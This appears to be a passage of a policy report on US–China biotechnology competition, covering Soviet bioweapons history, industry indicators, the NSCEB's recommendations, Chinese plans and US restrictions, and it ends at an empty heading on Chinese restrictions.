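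The new program used genetic engineering, then a young technology, to make germs better suited to war, such as anthrax bacteria that resisted several antibiotics. It employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, which posed as part of the civilian drug industry. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that senior ministers were still discussing how to conceal the program while Mikhail Gorbachev was in power and promoting openness. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed, but Russia has since gone back to denying it.

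The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the program that the United States was secretly developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. All the former weapons scientists interviewed by Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg had attended these briefings, and some thought the claims were crude propaganda. Zilinskas believes the heads of Soviet intelligence knew that the American program had ended but didn't necessarily tell the people below them. Soviet military intelligence also habitually exaggerated American strength, which helped the generals get money for new weapons.

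Zilinskas's own explanation is more about ambition within the Soviet Union. Soviet biology had fallen decades behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. The weapons program was doing so badly by the late 1960s that military commanders considered closing it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted money for modern biology. He reportedly wrote a memo in 1970 or early 1971 arguing that the country needed genetic engineering for its defense. He is also said, perhaps wrongly, to have remarked that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

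Ovchinnikov's main military ally was Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological weapons, who wanted to save his program. Both men could argue that American scientists were about to turn genetic engineering into a weapon. The timing also helped their request for money, because the Soviet military liked to copy any new Western technology, feared war with both the United States and China, and expected to keep the program secret. Many of the former weapons scientists thought China was the intended target. They cited the size of its population and did not mention Chinese biological weapons.

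This account is plausible, but much of it is reconstruction. The military archives remain closed, and none of the scientists who talked was cleared to know why the leadership made its decision. Zilinskas sometimes fills the gaps too confidently. For example, he writes that Smirnov had "undoubtedly" received two articles about American interest in genetic weapons, but one of them appeared in 1977, years after the decision. Leitenberg and Zilinskas were more cautious in their history of the program. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes them as saying that they could not definitively resolve some of the most important questions, including why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons and whom it meant to attack.

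### What the American deceptions did

American intelligence had encouraged the Soviet belief in a hidden program. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, described the operation in *Polyakov's Run* (2000). Dmitri Polyakov, a general in Soviet military intelligence, was secretly working for the United States. He and other sources passed Moscow false information that the Americans were still developing biological weapons despite Nixon's announcement.

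The FBI ran a similar deception about chemical weapons through Joe Cassidy, an army sergeant whom the journalist David Wise discusses in C-SPAN's *Cassidy's Run* (2000). Cassidy posed as a traitor for two decades and gave his Soviet contacts a mix of real and false documents. A newsletter item reprinted in Lobster's *Cold War Stories* reports Garthoff's view that this operation, too, may have spurred Soviet work on more lethal agents.

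Historians think the deceptions had some effect on the Soviet program but reject the simple account that the deceptions created it. Leitenberg and Zilinskas see the largest effect on anthrax work. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes their judgment that false American stories "may have led to the massive expansion" of that work. They are more confident that Soviet officials increased production of one anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same.

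The dates support the narrower claim that the deception enlarged a program Soviet leaders already backed. Moscow stepped up its work in January 1973, at about the time it was receiving the false information, but it had approved the larger program more than a year earlier. The deception could have played a bigger role if important false reports arrived before that approval.

An earlier episode also suggests that fear of American work was not enough by itself to drive the Soviet program. Zilinskas quotes Garthoff on a secret Soviet decree of August 1967 that reviewed the evidence of a large American chemical and biological program and called for matching preparations. Garthoff never obtained the decree, only a reference to it in an index. The American program was real at the time, so Soviet leaders had a better reason to respond than they would have a few years later. Yet their biological program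 stagnated, and it revived only after Ovchinnikov and Smirnov took up genetic engineering.

The deceptions probably did most of their harm by making Nixon's decision less believable. Washington was publicly destroying its weapons while its agents told Moscow that the destruction was a sham. Even without the deceptions, Soviet officials could have suspected that weapons work had moved to universities and private companies, and the United States had no way to prove that it hadn't.

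### The biodefense projects disclosed in 2001

The United States learned the true size of the Soviet program from scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992. It didn't go back to making biological weapons. It did, however, begin secret defensive projects to study what an enemy might do, and on September 4, 2001, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad described three of them in *The New York Times*:

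- In Project Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a model of a small Soviet germ bomb to learn how well it would work.
- In Project Bacchus, the Pentagon bought ordinary commercial equipment and assembled a small germ factory in Nevada. It made only harmless bacteria. The purpose was to find out whether terrorists could build such a plant without anyone noticing.
- In Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had genetically modified, to see whether it could defeat the vaccine that American soldiers received.

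Each project had a sensible defensive purpose. But American analysts who found Russia testing germ bombs, hiding a production plant and making vaccine-resistant anthrax would almost certainly have reported a weapons program. The United States had left the projects out of its yearly declarations to other BWC members, and they became public weeks after it rejected a draft agreement on inspections. Clear Vision was the hardest to defend legally, because the BWC's exception for protective work covers germs but not devices designed to spread them in war. Officials in the Clinton administration had disagreed about whether the project was allowed.

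Malet and Rogers (2012), in *Biological Weapons and Security Dilemmas*, argue that defenders have to make and test the agents they fear, so Jervis's hope that states can protect themselves without endangering others doesn't hold in biology. On their account, each superpower's researchers had to assume that the other side would exploit every new technique. They also thought American biodefense after 2001 was likely to push rivals into starting their own programs, and they call the American preoccupation with biological threats a potential "self-fulfilling prophecy".

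Weeks after the *Times* report, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefense laboratory, sent them. The attack shows that defensive programs can be dangerous, but not that they make other countries build weapons. No public evidence links a foreign weapons program to the three projects or to the much larger biodefense effort that followed the letters.

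### Is a weapons race "highly unlikely"?

Cross and Carus conclude that a biological arms race is "highly unlikely". Their argument starts with the weapons' poor record in war. Slides from the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021) list covert German use in the First World War, Japan's attacks on China, some clandestine use against Germany in Europe, and very little use since 1945. Even the Soviet Union never finished a biological warhead for its long-range missiles, and nobody outside Russia has found a clear Soviet plan for using germs on the battlefield.

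Stigma makes the weapons even less attractive, because a government can't gain prestige from something it has to hide. Cross and Carus also emphasize that programs often began with a few enthusiastic scientists, such as Shiro Ishii in Japan, Paul Fildes in Britain and Wouter Basson in South Africa. These men had only vague ideas of what the weapons would be for, and in some programs people looked for a military purpose only after work had begun. If programs grow out of individual scientists' ambitions, a rival's progress won't necessarily set off a race.

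The argument that biological weapons have little military use is fairly strong. States have hardly ever used them, and a secret germ arsenal can't deter an enemy. Non-use is weaker evidence in the case of nuclear weapons. No country has used one since 1945, but few people think they are useless, because they can deter an enemy without being used.

The argument about bureaucratic motives is weaker, because domestic ambition and fear of a rival often work together. Ovchinnikov may have cared mainly about funding for biology, but he got it by warning about the Americans. A modern scientist or general could do the same with a report on Chinese or American biotechnology. Cross and Carus accept that fear of an enemy's biological weapons motivated some programs, especially before the BWC, and doubt only that it was the main reason.

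They also point out that for ten years Russia has accused the United States of running secret weapons laboratories, and that no country has responded by starting a program. This is evidence against the idea that any suspicion will set off a race, but most governments never believed the accusations. It is also hard to check that no country has responded. The extent of the Soviet program stayed secret for nearly 18 years after Moscow approved its expansion, until a defector revealed it.

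Other writers think new technology has made the historical record a poor guide. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Biology's Tectonic Shifts and Novel Risks* warns that case studies of old programs may not account for radical changes in biotechnology. NTI (2025) argues that the main deterrent for states, apart from morality and treaties, was the danger that a germ would come back to infect its users, and that biological AI tools have changed this calculation. Some leaders may already expect biology to produce more useful weapons. *The Technologies and International Politics of Genetic Warfare* (2021) notes that Vladimir Putin predicted in 2012 that future weapons, including "genetic" ones, would be as effective as nuclear weapons but more politically acceptable.

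Cross and Carus call this way of thinking technological determinism. They reply that biology has advanced enormously since the 1970s, yet the number of suspected programs has fallen. This decline is evidence that better tools don't automatically lead governments to build weapons. Malet and Rogers's warning about American biodefense has not come true either, as far as anyone can tell.

The Soviet case fits the critics' argument better than Cross and Carus allow. A new technology rescued a failing Soviet weapons program years before anyone knew how well the technology would work. Cross and Carus treat the Soviet program as an anomaly because it was so much larger than the others, which is reasonable for predicting what an average country will do. But an arms race between great powers would involve countries much more like the Soviet Union than like Rhodesia, which used its small program to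 poison guerrillas. Only a handful of the two dozen known programs belonged to great powers that could afford to build on a large scale. Most of those cases are still partly secret, and so few of them can support calling a weapons race unlikely, but not "highly unlikely".

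## Industrial and scientific figures: who is ahead, and are they racing?

The United States has the more influential medical science and much more private capital. China tests drugs faster and more cheaply, and it dominates large parts of biological manufacturing. China barely competed in new drugs fifteen years ago and now does, so the commercial race is real. It is harder to show that either government spends more because of the other. American officials often talk about China but have secured little new funding, while China is spending heavily under policies much older than the current alarm in Washington.

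### Clinical trials and new drugs

The number of clinical trials started each year gives an early idea of where future medicines will come from. *The tale of two cities* (2026), a set of comparisons by the American health innovation group Cure, uses counts from the data company IQVIA. China's share of the world's trial starts rose from 1 percent in 2009 to 32 percent in 2025, just behind the American share of 35 percent. China's share of cancer trial starts was 39 percent.

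The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created to review the field and advise on it, puts China further ahead. NSCEB's *U.S. vs. China*, published in June 2026, reports that China was already starting more trials than any other country in 2024. Counts can differ because some assign a trial to the country where the patients are and others to the country where the company is headquartered. Some may also leave out trials run by universities and hospitals. On either count, China starts far more trials than it did in 2009 and is now close to the United States.

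Some trials in China test foreign drugs. Many American companies now run their first human trials there because such trials cost an estimated 50 to 60 percent less. Cure also reports that Chinese companies get from a discovery to an application for human testing 50 to 70 percent faster than companies elsewhere.

American rules helped to bring this about. In 2008, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States, began to accept foreign trial data in drug applications. Bollyky (2026), in *Maintaining America’s Leadership in Biomedical Innovation*, told a House subcommittee that China responded with sweeping reforms, including signing up to the international standards for trials. China was responding to an American move, but that move opened a market, and China responded by selling into it.

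Chinese companies supply about a third of the new compounds entering development in the United States, according to a 2024 journal article that Cure cites. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports in *China aims to cement its place at forefront of biomedical innovation* (2026) that China had 4,751 innovative drugs in development at the end of 2025, a third of the global total and more than any other country.

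These totals count copycat drugs and breakthroughs equally, and most drugs that reach human trials fail. China's own targets suggest that its lead is smaller in the most original work. The government wants Chinese companies to develop at least 25 percent of the world's first-in-class drugs by 2030. These are drugs that work in a way no earlier drug does. China already has a third of all drugs in development, so it would have little reason to set that target unless its share of first-in-class drugs was lower.

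### Licensing deals

In a licensing deal, one company pays another for the right to develop and sell its drug. Chinese companies made 94 international licensing or merger deals in 2025, up from 71 the year before, and nearly half were with American partners. China's industry ministry put the value of licensing deals for innovative drugs at more than $100 billion in the first half of 2026, according to China Daily's *Leapfrog progress reported in innovative drug sector*, and by mid-September Xinhua put the total above $120 billion.

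Totals like these usually include payments that are owed only if a drug passes its trials and sells well. Major foreign drugmakers spent $3.15 billion on Chinese-developed molecules in 2024, according to a timeline by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Growth since then explains some of the difference, but most of it is probably money that was promised but not paid.

The deals are better evidence of interdependence than of Chinese dominance. An American company that has licensed a Chinese drug profits when the Chinese laboratory has done good work, and some of its managers now lobby for the relationship to continue. *At BIO, tension over China biotech deal regulation looms* (Wu, 2026) reports that investors and executives at the US biotechnology industry's annual convention in June worried that blanket bans on Chinese deals would hold back American entrepreneurs. Chinese firms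 are gaining bargaining power, though. One pharmaceutical executive told a Cure roundtable that two years earlier they had wanted cash or a Western partner's approval. The best of them can now list their shares in Hong Kong or wait for more data, so they drive harder bargains.

### Papers and patents

Cure compared the ten American and ten Chinese institutions that publish the most biomedical research. The two groups published almost the same amount between 2020 and 2024. Cure then measured the influence of their papers by how often other scientists cited them, relative to papers from the same field and year. The American institutions scored 2.38 and the Chinese ones 1.82, where 1.0 is the average for work funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

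The American advantage was largest in cell therapy (3.62 to 1.91), which includes treatments that re-engineer a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. In AI drug discovery it was 3.45 to 2.26, although China published more papers. American researchers also work more closely with industry. Nine percent of their papers had an author from a company, compared with 3.3 percent in China.

The result reverses for synthetic biology, the design of new biological systems, which matters at least as much for manufacturing as for medicine. China produces more than three times as much high-impact research in this field as the United States, according to *Biopower* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS. Citations are an imperfect measure in both cases, since scientists tend to cite colleagues they know, and ten elite institutions may not resemble the rest of a country's laboratories.

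The NSCEB said in April 2025 that the United States had more biotechnology patents, companies and Nobel Prize winners than any other country. Nobel Prizes mostly reward work from decades ago, and in a patent count a worthless filing counts the same as the patent on a bestselling drug. These figures measure what the United States has built up, and they change slowly when a rival catches up.

### What 117 Americans thought

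From June 11 to 17, 2026, Cure asked 117 senior people in American biomedicine to compare the two countries on 35 measures in six areas. Sixty-one worked in industry and 56 in academic research. They included chief executives, founders and heads of university offices that license discoveries to companies. For each measure, Cure gave the point to the country that most respondents picked, or scored a tie where opinion was divided.

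| Area | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific discovery | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Clinical development | 0 | 7 |
| Technology transfer | 5 | 0 |
| Capital and commercialization | 5 | 0 |
| Supply chain | 0 | 6 |
| Talent | 5 | 0 |

The area scores add up to 18.5 for the United States and 16.5 for China, which Cure reports as 19 to 16. Three quarters of respondents said the United States leads but China is catching up fast, and 85 percent expected the American lead to last ten years or less.

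The survey records opinions, all of them from Americans. Few respondents could have been equally well informed about Chinese supply chains, venture capital and universities. The scoring also exaggerates the differences between countries, because a country that wins a narrow majority on every measure gets the same score as one that wins unanimously.

Cure and its respondents also have interests in the answer. Cure is an affiliate of the investment firm Deerfield Management, according to the South China Morning Post. Of the respondents, 81 percent wanted the government to restore research funding, which pays for much of the work at universities like theirs. The Post quotes Cure's chief executive, Seema Kumar, as saying that most respondents "see China as an existential threat", but Cure's fact sheet reports only that 62 percent called China a "significant or existential" competitive threat,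 without separating the two answers.

Still, Beasley (2026) reported for Reuters that the respondents were more concerned about their own government's cuts to American research funding than about Chinese competition. This makes the survey harder to use as evidence of a race, since a country can lose ground without another overtaking it.

### Money and factories

American companies have much better access to private investment than Chinese companies. The NSCEB says that American capital markets are four times the size of China's, although that figure covers every industry. It also reports that China's spending on drug research grew 400-fold over a decade, but a multiple that large depends mostly on how small the starting figure was.

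China's total public funding is hard to calculate. The central government and provinces use "guidance funds", which combine state and private money to invest in favored industries. At their peak in 2021, about 1,800 of these funds aimed to raise more than $1.5 trillion. But that figure was a goal and covered all industries, and the NSCEB itself notes that many such funds fail because of cautious partners and misuse of money.

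Commitments specific to biotechnology are still large. The state-owned Bank of China has pledged at least 1 trillion yuan (about $147 billion) in financing for biomedicine from 2026 to 2030, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Bank of China unveils 1 trillion yuan biomedicine support plan in Shanghai* (2026). Much of that is presumably loans that companies will have to repay. The city of Beijing has a health industry fund of 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion), according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Leads China as Its Pharmaceutical and Healthcare Industry Generates a Revenue* (2026).

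China's advantage is clearest in production. According to Xinhua's *China aims to double biomanufacturing output value by 2030* (2026), China makes more than 70 percent of the world's bio-fermentation products (goods that microbes produce in tanks), and its biomanufacturing output reached 1.1 trillion yuan (about $164 billion) in 2025. That total includes food and food additives as well as drugs. CNAS estimates that China exports about 40 percent of the world's active pharmaceutical ingredients, the parts of a medicine that have the medical effect. In 2008, American factories still made nearly all the amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, that Americans took. Bollyky testified that 92 percent of the drug's key ingredients now come from China.

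Yet China's industry ministry listed several weaknesses when it explained its latest plan: too little original work on industrial microbes and enzymes, shortcomings in production equipment, and too few plants for testing processes at medium scale, according to Yicai Global's *China Aims to Double Biomanufacturing Output by 2030*. Even the largest producer of fermented goods can depend on other countries for the best microbes.

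Yin Ye, who runs the Chinese genomics company BGI, told the Chinese-language Global Times that the overall gap is small because the United States and China use the same basic tool in biomanufacturing, the living cell, and neither fully understands it. In computer chips, he said, the United States has better machines for etching circuits, and China can't match the results without them. If Yin is right, the United States has no single machine it could withhold to stop Chinese biotechnology, as it has tried to do with chips.

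Of these indicators, manufacturing capacity is the most closely connected to weapons. Large tanks that grow harmless microbes could in principle grow dangerous ones, and the Soviet Union hid its weapons program behind a civilian drug industry. But capacity shows only what a country could attempt. Judging countries by capacity alone would make China the leading suspect, because it makes so many food additives, and would also cast suspicion on Denmark and Switzerland.

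### The NSCEB's warning

The American case for treating biotechnology as a race rests heavily on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB). Its 12 commissioners included four members of Congress, and its staff consulted more than 1,800 people before it published its final report on April 8, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) counts 49 recommendations in it.

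The NSCEB concluded that China was "quickly ascending to biotechnology dominance" and that the United States might fall behind for good if it didn't act within three years. The commission wanted the government to spend at least $15 billion over five years, mainly to attract private investment, and proposed a two-track strategy to "make America innovate faster, and slow China down." The first track includes a coordination office in the White House, simpler regulation, an investment fund and a network of factories where companies can scale up production. The second would limit dealings with certain Chinese suppliers, investors and data users. The commission also recommended working with China, "where prudent", on standards for preventing accidents and misuse.

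The report describes a hypothetical scenario in which Chinese researchers develop a drug that cures cancer. During a crisis over Taiwan, China stops exporting the drug, and Americans protest to demand that their government abandon the island. The worry behind it is reasonable. In late 2024, China cut off American access to gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. In a trade group survey that year, 79 percent of American biopharmaceutical companies relied on Chinese firms for at least part of their manufacturing.

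The claim that the United States could never catch up is much weaker. The commissioners expect biotechnology to have a "ChatGPT moment", after which whoever is second will stay second. But early leads in biotechnology can be lost, since China went from 1 percent of trial starts to near parity with the United States in 16 years, even though the United States had better universities and far more money. Supply chains may be different, because rebuilding a factory takes years and a cheaper foreign competitor can put it out of business again. That is a reason to make some medicines at home, regardless of which country discovers new ones.

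The NSCEB was also an advocate. Congress asked it to consider what investments would advance American biotechnology, and it called for more investment. CNAS had called for $20 billion three months earlier and described that as a minimum. In November 2026, the industry's main lobby group published a seven-part proposal to speed up American drug development and counter China's rise (Wu, 2026, *BIO unveils plan for US to remain biotech’s ‘global leader’*). This doesn't make their figures wrong, but organizations that want money have a reason to choose the figures on which China looks strongest, and most of the well-known American comparisons come from such organizations.

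### China's 2026 plans

In March 2026, China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The plan sets priorities for the whole economy, and officials then write more detailed plans for individual industries.

EUCLERA's translated *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan* lists biomanufacturing as one of six technologies, including chips and machine tools, in which planners want "decisive breakthroughs" and promise "unconventional measures" to achieve them. They also want work on gene editing, building artificial living systems and software for designing organisms.

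Ten government agencies published the plan for the drug industry in September. The $522 billion "biotech industry" in American coverage comes from the plan's main target, which Global Times' *China unveils a new five-year plan for developing pharmaceutical industry* (2026) gives as 3.5 trillion yuan. That target is for the combined revenue of all pharmaceutical companies with sales above a low threshold, which Xinhua gives as 20 million yuan (about $3 million) a year. It therefore covers makers of ordinary generic pills as well as biotechnology firms. Planners expect the part of the industry that develops innovative drugs to grow by at least 20 percent a year.

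A separate plan for biomanufacturing, China's first at the national level, followed on November 30. China aims to double output by 2030 and create ten industrial clusters, each with revenue of more than 50 billion yuan. Doubling output in five years requires growth of about 15 percent a year. These are sales targets for food ingredients, drugs and materials, not military spending, which could pass Michael Wallace's test for an arms race if it rose that fast in two rival countries.

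The army does have a part in Chinese planning. Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) finds that the plan promotes common civilian and military standards and a "green channel" for bringing scientific advances into military use. The NSCEB goes much further, arguing that because of military-civil fusion any Chinese advance in biotechnology is "directly enhancing Chinese military strength". That can't be true of most of the advances in these figures. A new psoriasis drug, for example, has little military use even if the policy gives the army access to it. Counting every commercial gain as a military gain also makes it impossible to tell a trade rival from an enemy.

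### Two governments in five areas

In June 2026, 14 months into its three-year window, the NSCEB compared what the two governments had done in five areas it considered priorities.

| Area | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy | None yet; a bill from April 2025 would create a national initiative | A priority for 20 years, renewed in the 2026 plan |
| Regulation | Bottlenecks; bills from September 2025 would speed up approval | A faster two-track system for drugs, after reforms in the 2010s |
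| Infrastructure | $400 million for shared pilot plants in fiscal 2023 and 2024; three planned sites, none operating | Partnerships with 43 companies to build pilot plants, from 2025 |
| Investment | Strong private markets; a bill from December 2025 would create a public fund | Guidance funds, including a new national venture capital fund |
| Data | Bills from March 2026 to collect and standardize biological data | A national data system, including a network for biological data |

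The table is a damning list of what Congress hadn't done, but it mostly compares American bills with Chinese policy documents, so it offers little evidence of results on either side. It also leaves out the NIH, which had a budget of about $47 billion in 2024 and has no Chinese equivalent of the same size.

In a press release, the NSCEB (2026) drew a bolder conclusion, that China was "actively running the NSCEB's playbook" by using strategies outlined in the April 2025 report. The dates don't support this, because by the NSCEB's own account, China reformed its drug regulation in the 2010s, its guidance funds peaked in 2021, and its work on biological data goes back ten years. The NSCEB more likely recommended several things because China was already doing them.

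### Europe, South Korea and Japan

Other governments also have plans. CNAS reports that France has put roughly $9.5 billion into biomedical research through its Innovation Santé 2030 program. Britain's main asset is the UK Biobank, which gives researchers access to the complete genomes of 500,000 people. South Korea wants to move 30 percent of its manufacturing to biological methods within a decade, and Japan has committed $3 billion to its biotechnology industry.

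Rostoum (2026) argues in *Allies in Innovation* that the European Union and the United States would be formidable together, but that their regulations differ, they don't coordinate funding, and they quarrel over trade. In June 2026, the American government opened an investigation into what it sees as Germany's underpayment for innovative medicines. If it thought of biotechnology mainly as a security contest with China, it would probably have been gentler with an ally. Much of the biotechnology competition is about who pays for drugs and who profits from them, and the United States disputes both with its allies too.

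### Biological data and laboratories for AI

The public collections of DNA and protein sequences used to train biological AI models are far from complete, so both countries are trying to collect more data and store it in forms that AI systems can use.

The NSCEB proposed a "Web of Biological Data" under the Department of Energy, giving researchers a single point of entry to high-quality data sets. It also wanted to sequence the organisms on American public lands and set up biotechnology centers at the national laboratories. By June 2026, Congress had bills for some of this but had passed little of it. The main exception was a section of the 2026 defense law on preparing the Pentagon's biological data for AI. President Trump's executive order on the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to apply AI to science, has a related provision, and it also requires the Department of Energy to review which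 laboratories could use robots to run experiments that an AI system directs.

China started earlier, opening the China National GeneBank, a store of genetic samples and sequences in Shenzhen, in 2016. BGI is co-sponsoring another large repository in the same city. The 2026 plan calls for a national data system with sections for health and other fields. A 2025 plan described by China's State Council promised a "robust data system" across the drug industry by 2030.

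The new biomanufacturing plan connects this data to factories. According to Yicai Global, China will develop AI models that design biological systems and the cells used in production. It will also build production lines that adjust their own settings, and digital copies of fermentation tanks on which engineers can test changes before making them. Planners want manufacturers to share data from real production. This could give China an advantage that is hard to copy, because the company that runs the most tanks also collects the most data on how to run them. But it is unclear whether Chinese companies will share such data with one another, since it is also their main trade secret.

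### Did spending follow the rival?

The first of the five predictions was that governments would use a rival's gains to justify spending more. The test is whether governments spent more, and didn't just talk about it, after a rival advanced in the same technology.

American officials cite competition with China, but funding hasn't risen to match. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a Senate committee that "China is now eating our lunch" (quoted in CKGSB Knowledge's *The rise of China’s biotech industry*). More than a year after the NSCEB asked for $15 billion, its own scorecard listed bills but no new funding on that scale. The $400 million for pilot plants came from the 2023 and 2024 budgets, before the NSCEB's final report. The government also cut research funding, and Fattorini (2026) reported that speakers at the June 2026 industry convention said this had made the country more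 vulnerable to China. Domestic politics has affected the open budget more than fear of China has, though secret military spending might look different.

The United States has taken less expensive measures. It has restricted some dealings with Chinese firms, and in June 2026 health officials announced steps to speed up drug research and "restore America's leadership in clinical trials", according to Semafor. This fits the prediction that a country will respond to a rival's advance in the same technology, except that the predicted response was spending and these measures are rules.

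China has the opposite pattern. It has funded biotechnology, but the funding is hard to trace to anything the United States did recently. The Congressional Research Service dates China's policy of relying on its own innovation to 2006. The State Council's 2012 *Bio-industry Development Plan* already called biology a strategic emerging industry and reported that output had been growing by 22.9 percent a year. It mentioned rivals in general terms, saying that developed and emerging economies were investing in biology to gain a competitive advantage. The *Special Plan for Biotechnology Innovation* for 2016 to 2020 spoke of seizing the "strategic high ground" in biotechnology, years before Congress created the NSCEB. The *Bioeconomy Development Plan* for 2021 to 2025 gave global technological trends, self-reliance and demand for health care as its main reasons.

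The newest documents are similar. The industry ministry justified the 2026 drug plan by citing China's aging population and growing demand for health care, according to Xinhua. The Five-Year Plan's opening assessment warns that "major-country rivalry is growing more intricate and intense than ever" but doesn't name the other country. Official reasons can hide real ones, and most readers in Beijing would have known the plan meant the United States. American pressure may well have made Chinese leaders more determined to be self-reliant, but the self-reliance policy is 20 years old and applies equally to chips, machine tools and software, so it would probably have reached biotechnology anyway.

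Timing also makes some supposed responses doubtful. In June 2025, two months after the NSCEB's report, China's industry ministry announced a plan for more than 20 biomanufacturing pilot platforms, according to MERICS. Officials had probably been preparing a national plan of that size since before the report.

Biological data is the best candidate for a case of one country spending in response to the other. The NSCEB cites an estimate that up to 80 percent of Chinese life science research depends on American data sets. In April 2025, the NIH blocked researchers in China from some of its health databases, and the NSCEB links China's effort to build an internal data network to restrictions of this kind. The GeneBank is older than the restrictions, so they didn't start the effort, but they gave Chinese officials a good reason to speed it up. If officials did so, China was responding to a US decision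 to withhold data that Chinese scientists had been using.

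## Government restrictions: is each side answering the other?

The United States has imposed most of the restrictions in biotechnology since 2024, and China has mostly protested. Few of the American measures answered a recent Chinese restriction. China's main controls, on human genetic material, date from 1998. The one time China clearly retaliated against an American biotechnology company, it was responding to tariffs. This is weak evidence of a spiral of retaliation, although both governments now have the legal tools for one.

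### What the United States restricts

The American measures apply to different groups, including federal agencies that buy equipment, scientists with Pentagon grants, companies that hold data, and investors.

| Measure | What it forbids, and to whom | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BIOSECURE Act | Federal agencies may not buy from "biotechnology companies of concern" or hire contractors who use those companies' products for the contract | Law since December 2025; the bans have not taken effect |
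| Section 1260H list | The Pentagon may not sign contracts with listed "Chinese military companies" | In force; 188 companies in the June 2026 edition |
| Section 1286 list | Scientists may not use Pentagon money for basic research with listed foreign institutions | In force; expanded in July 2026 |
| Bulk data rule | Americans may not give China or five other countries large sets of genetic data or human samples | In force since April 2025 |
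| COINS Act | Americans may not invest in certain Chinese companies in fields such as AI, chips and quantum computing | Law since December 2025; older rules apply until the Treasury finishes new ones |
| Treasury proposal under the COINS Act | Would extend the investment ban to much of biotechnology | Open for comment until December 7; final rule due by March 13, 2027 |

Early drafts of the BIOSECURE Act named the companies to avoid, but the final version names none. FDA Law Blog's *WuXi AppTec’s 1260H Listing Brings the BIOSECURE Act Back to Center Stage* (2026) explains that a company can now become a "company of concern" in two ways. It can appear on the Pentagon's 1260H list and work in biotechnology, or the White House budget office can put it on a separate list, which has not yet been published. When the act passed, the Pentagon's list already included the genomics company BGI and its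 former subsidiary MGI, which makes DNA sequencing machines. It didn't include WuXi AppTec, which develops and manufactures drugs for many American companies.

The next US moves on WuXi AppTec had little to do with anything the Chinese government did. In December 2025, nine Republican congressional leaders asked the Pentagon to list the company. The Pentagon added it in February 2026 and quickly withdrew the notice, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Pentagon adds WuXi AppTec to list of ‘Chinese military companies’*. It listed the company again on June 8. The Pentagon cited an indirect stake held by a Chinese state body and indirect affiliations with China's army and defense science agency, according to Goodwin's *BIOSECURE Update* (2026).

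WuXi AppTec sued over its listing, which it called "the product of political pressure" (CNA, *US judge blocks Pentagon from listing WuXi as Chinese military-linked firm*, 2026). A federal judge blocked the listing on August 7. The Pentagon removed the company in November but kept the right to list it again (Zhang, *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*, 2026). The court order suggests that the Pentagon had acted on a weak case, after pressure from Congress, but the order was preliminary and doesn't prove that WuXi AppTec has no military ties.

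The research-security list, named after Section 1286 of a defense law, affects more ordinary science. In July 2026, the Pentagon expanded it to 130 institutions, 88 of them Chinese, and said it wanted to stop unauthorized technology transfers. The additions included Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's leading general universities. China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) reports that the ban covers shared equipment and co-authored papers as well as grants. Denis Simon of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, told the newspaper that the US government was becoming less willing to distinguish elite civilian universities from defense laboratories.

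The data rule applies to genetic data on as few as 100 Americans, even with their names removed, because modern techniques can often identify people anyway. Mayer Brown's *Biotechnology and National Security* (2026), a law firm's survey, notes that a separate 2024 law stops data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to companies that foreign adversaries control, no matter how few people the data covers. In the same month as the data rule, the NIH decided to close some databases to researchers in China.

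The broadest measure is still a proposal, which the Treasury made on October 22, 2026. It would ban American investment in Chinese companies that engage in a long list of biological activities. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) gives the list, which includes engineering living systems to produce dangerous toxins or explosives, but also vaccines, antibodies, gene therapies and biofuels. Congress didn't require any of this, since the COINS Act doesn't name biotechnology and only lets the Treasury add fields.

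The proposal has large exceptions. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that it would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. *US targets Chinese biotech investment, but licensing deals remain exempt* (Barrie, 2026) reports that the rule would cover the popular "NewCo" deal, in which investors set up a new company around a Chinese drug and the Chinese developer keeps a share. A company could still license the same drug. The Treasury has also asked whether it should limit the drug category to advanced technologies, so the final rule may be much narrower.

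Some members of Congress want to close the licensing exception. In June 2026, Representatives John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, introduced the Biotech Investment National Security Act, which would put certain licensing deals under Treasury review. A Senate version followed in August, also with a sponsor from each party (Bergeson, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent “Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China”*).

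### What China restricts

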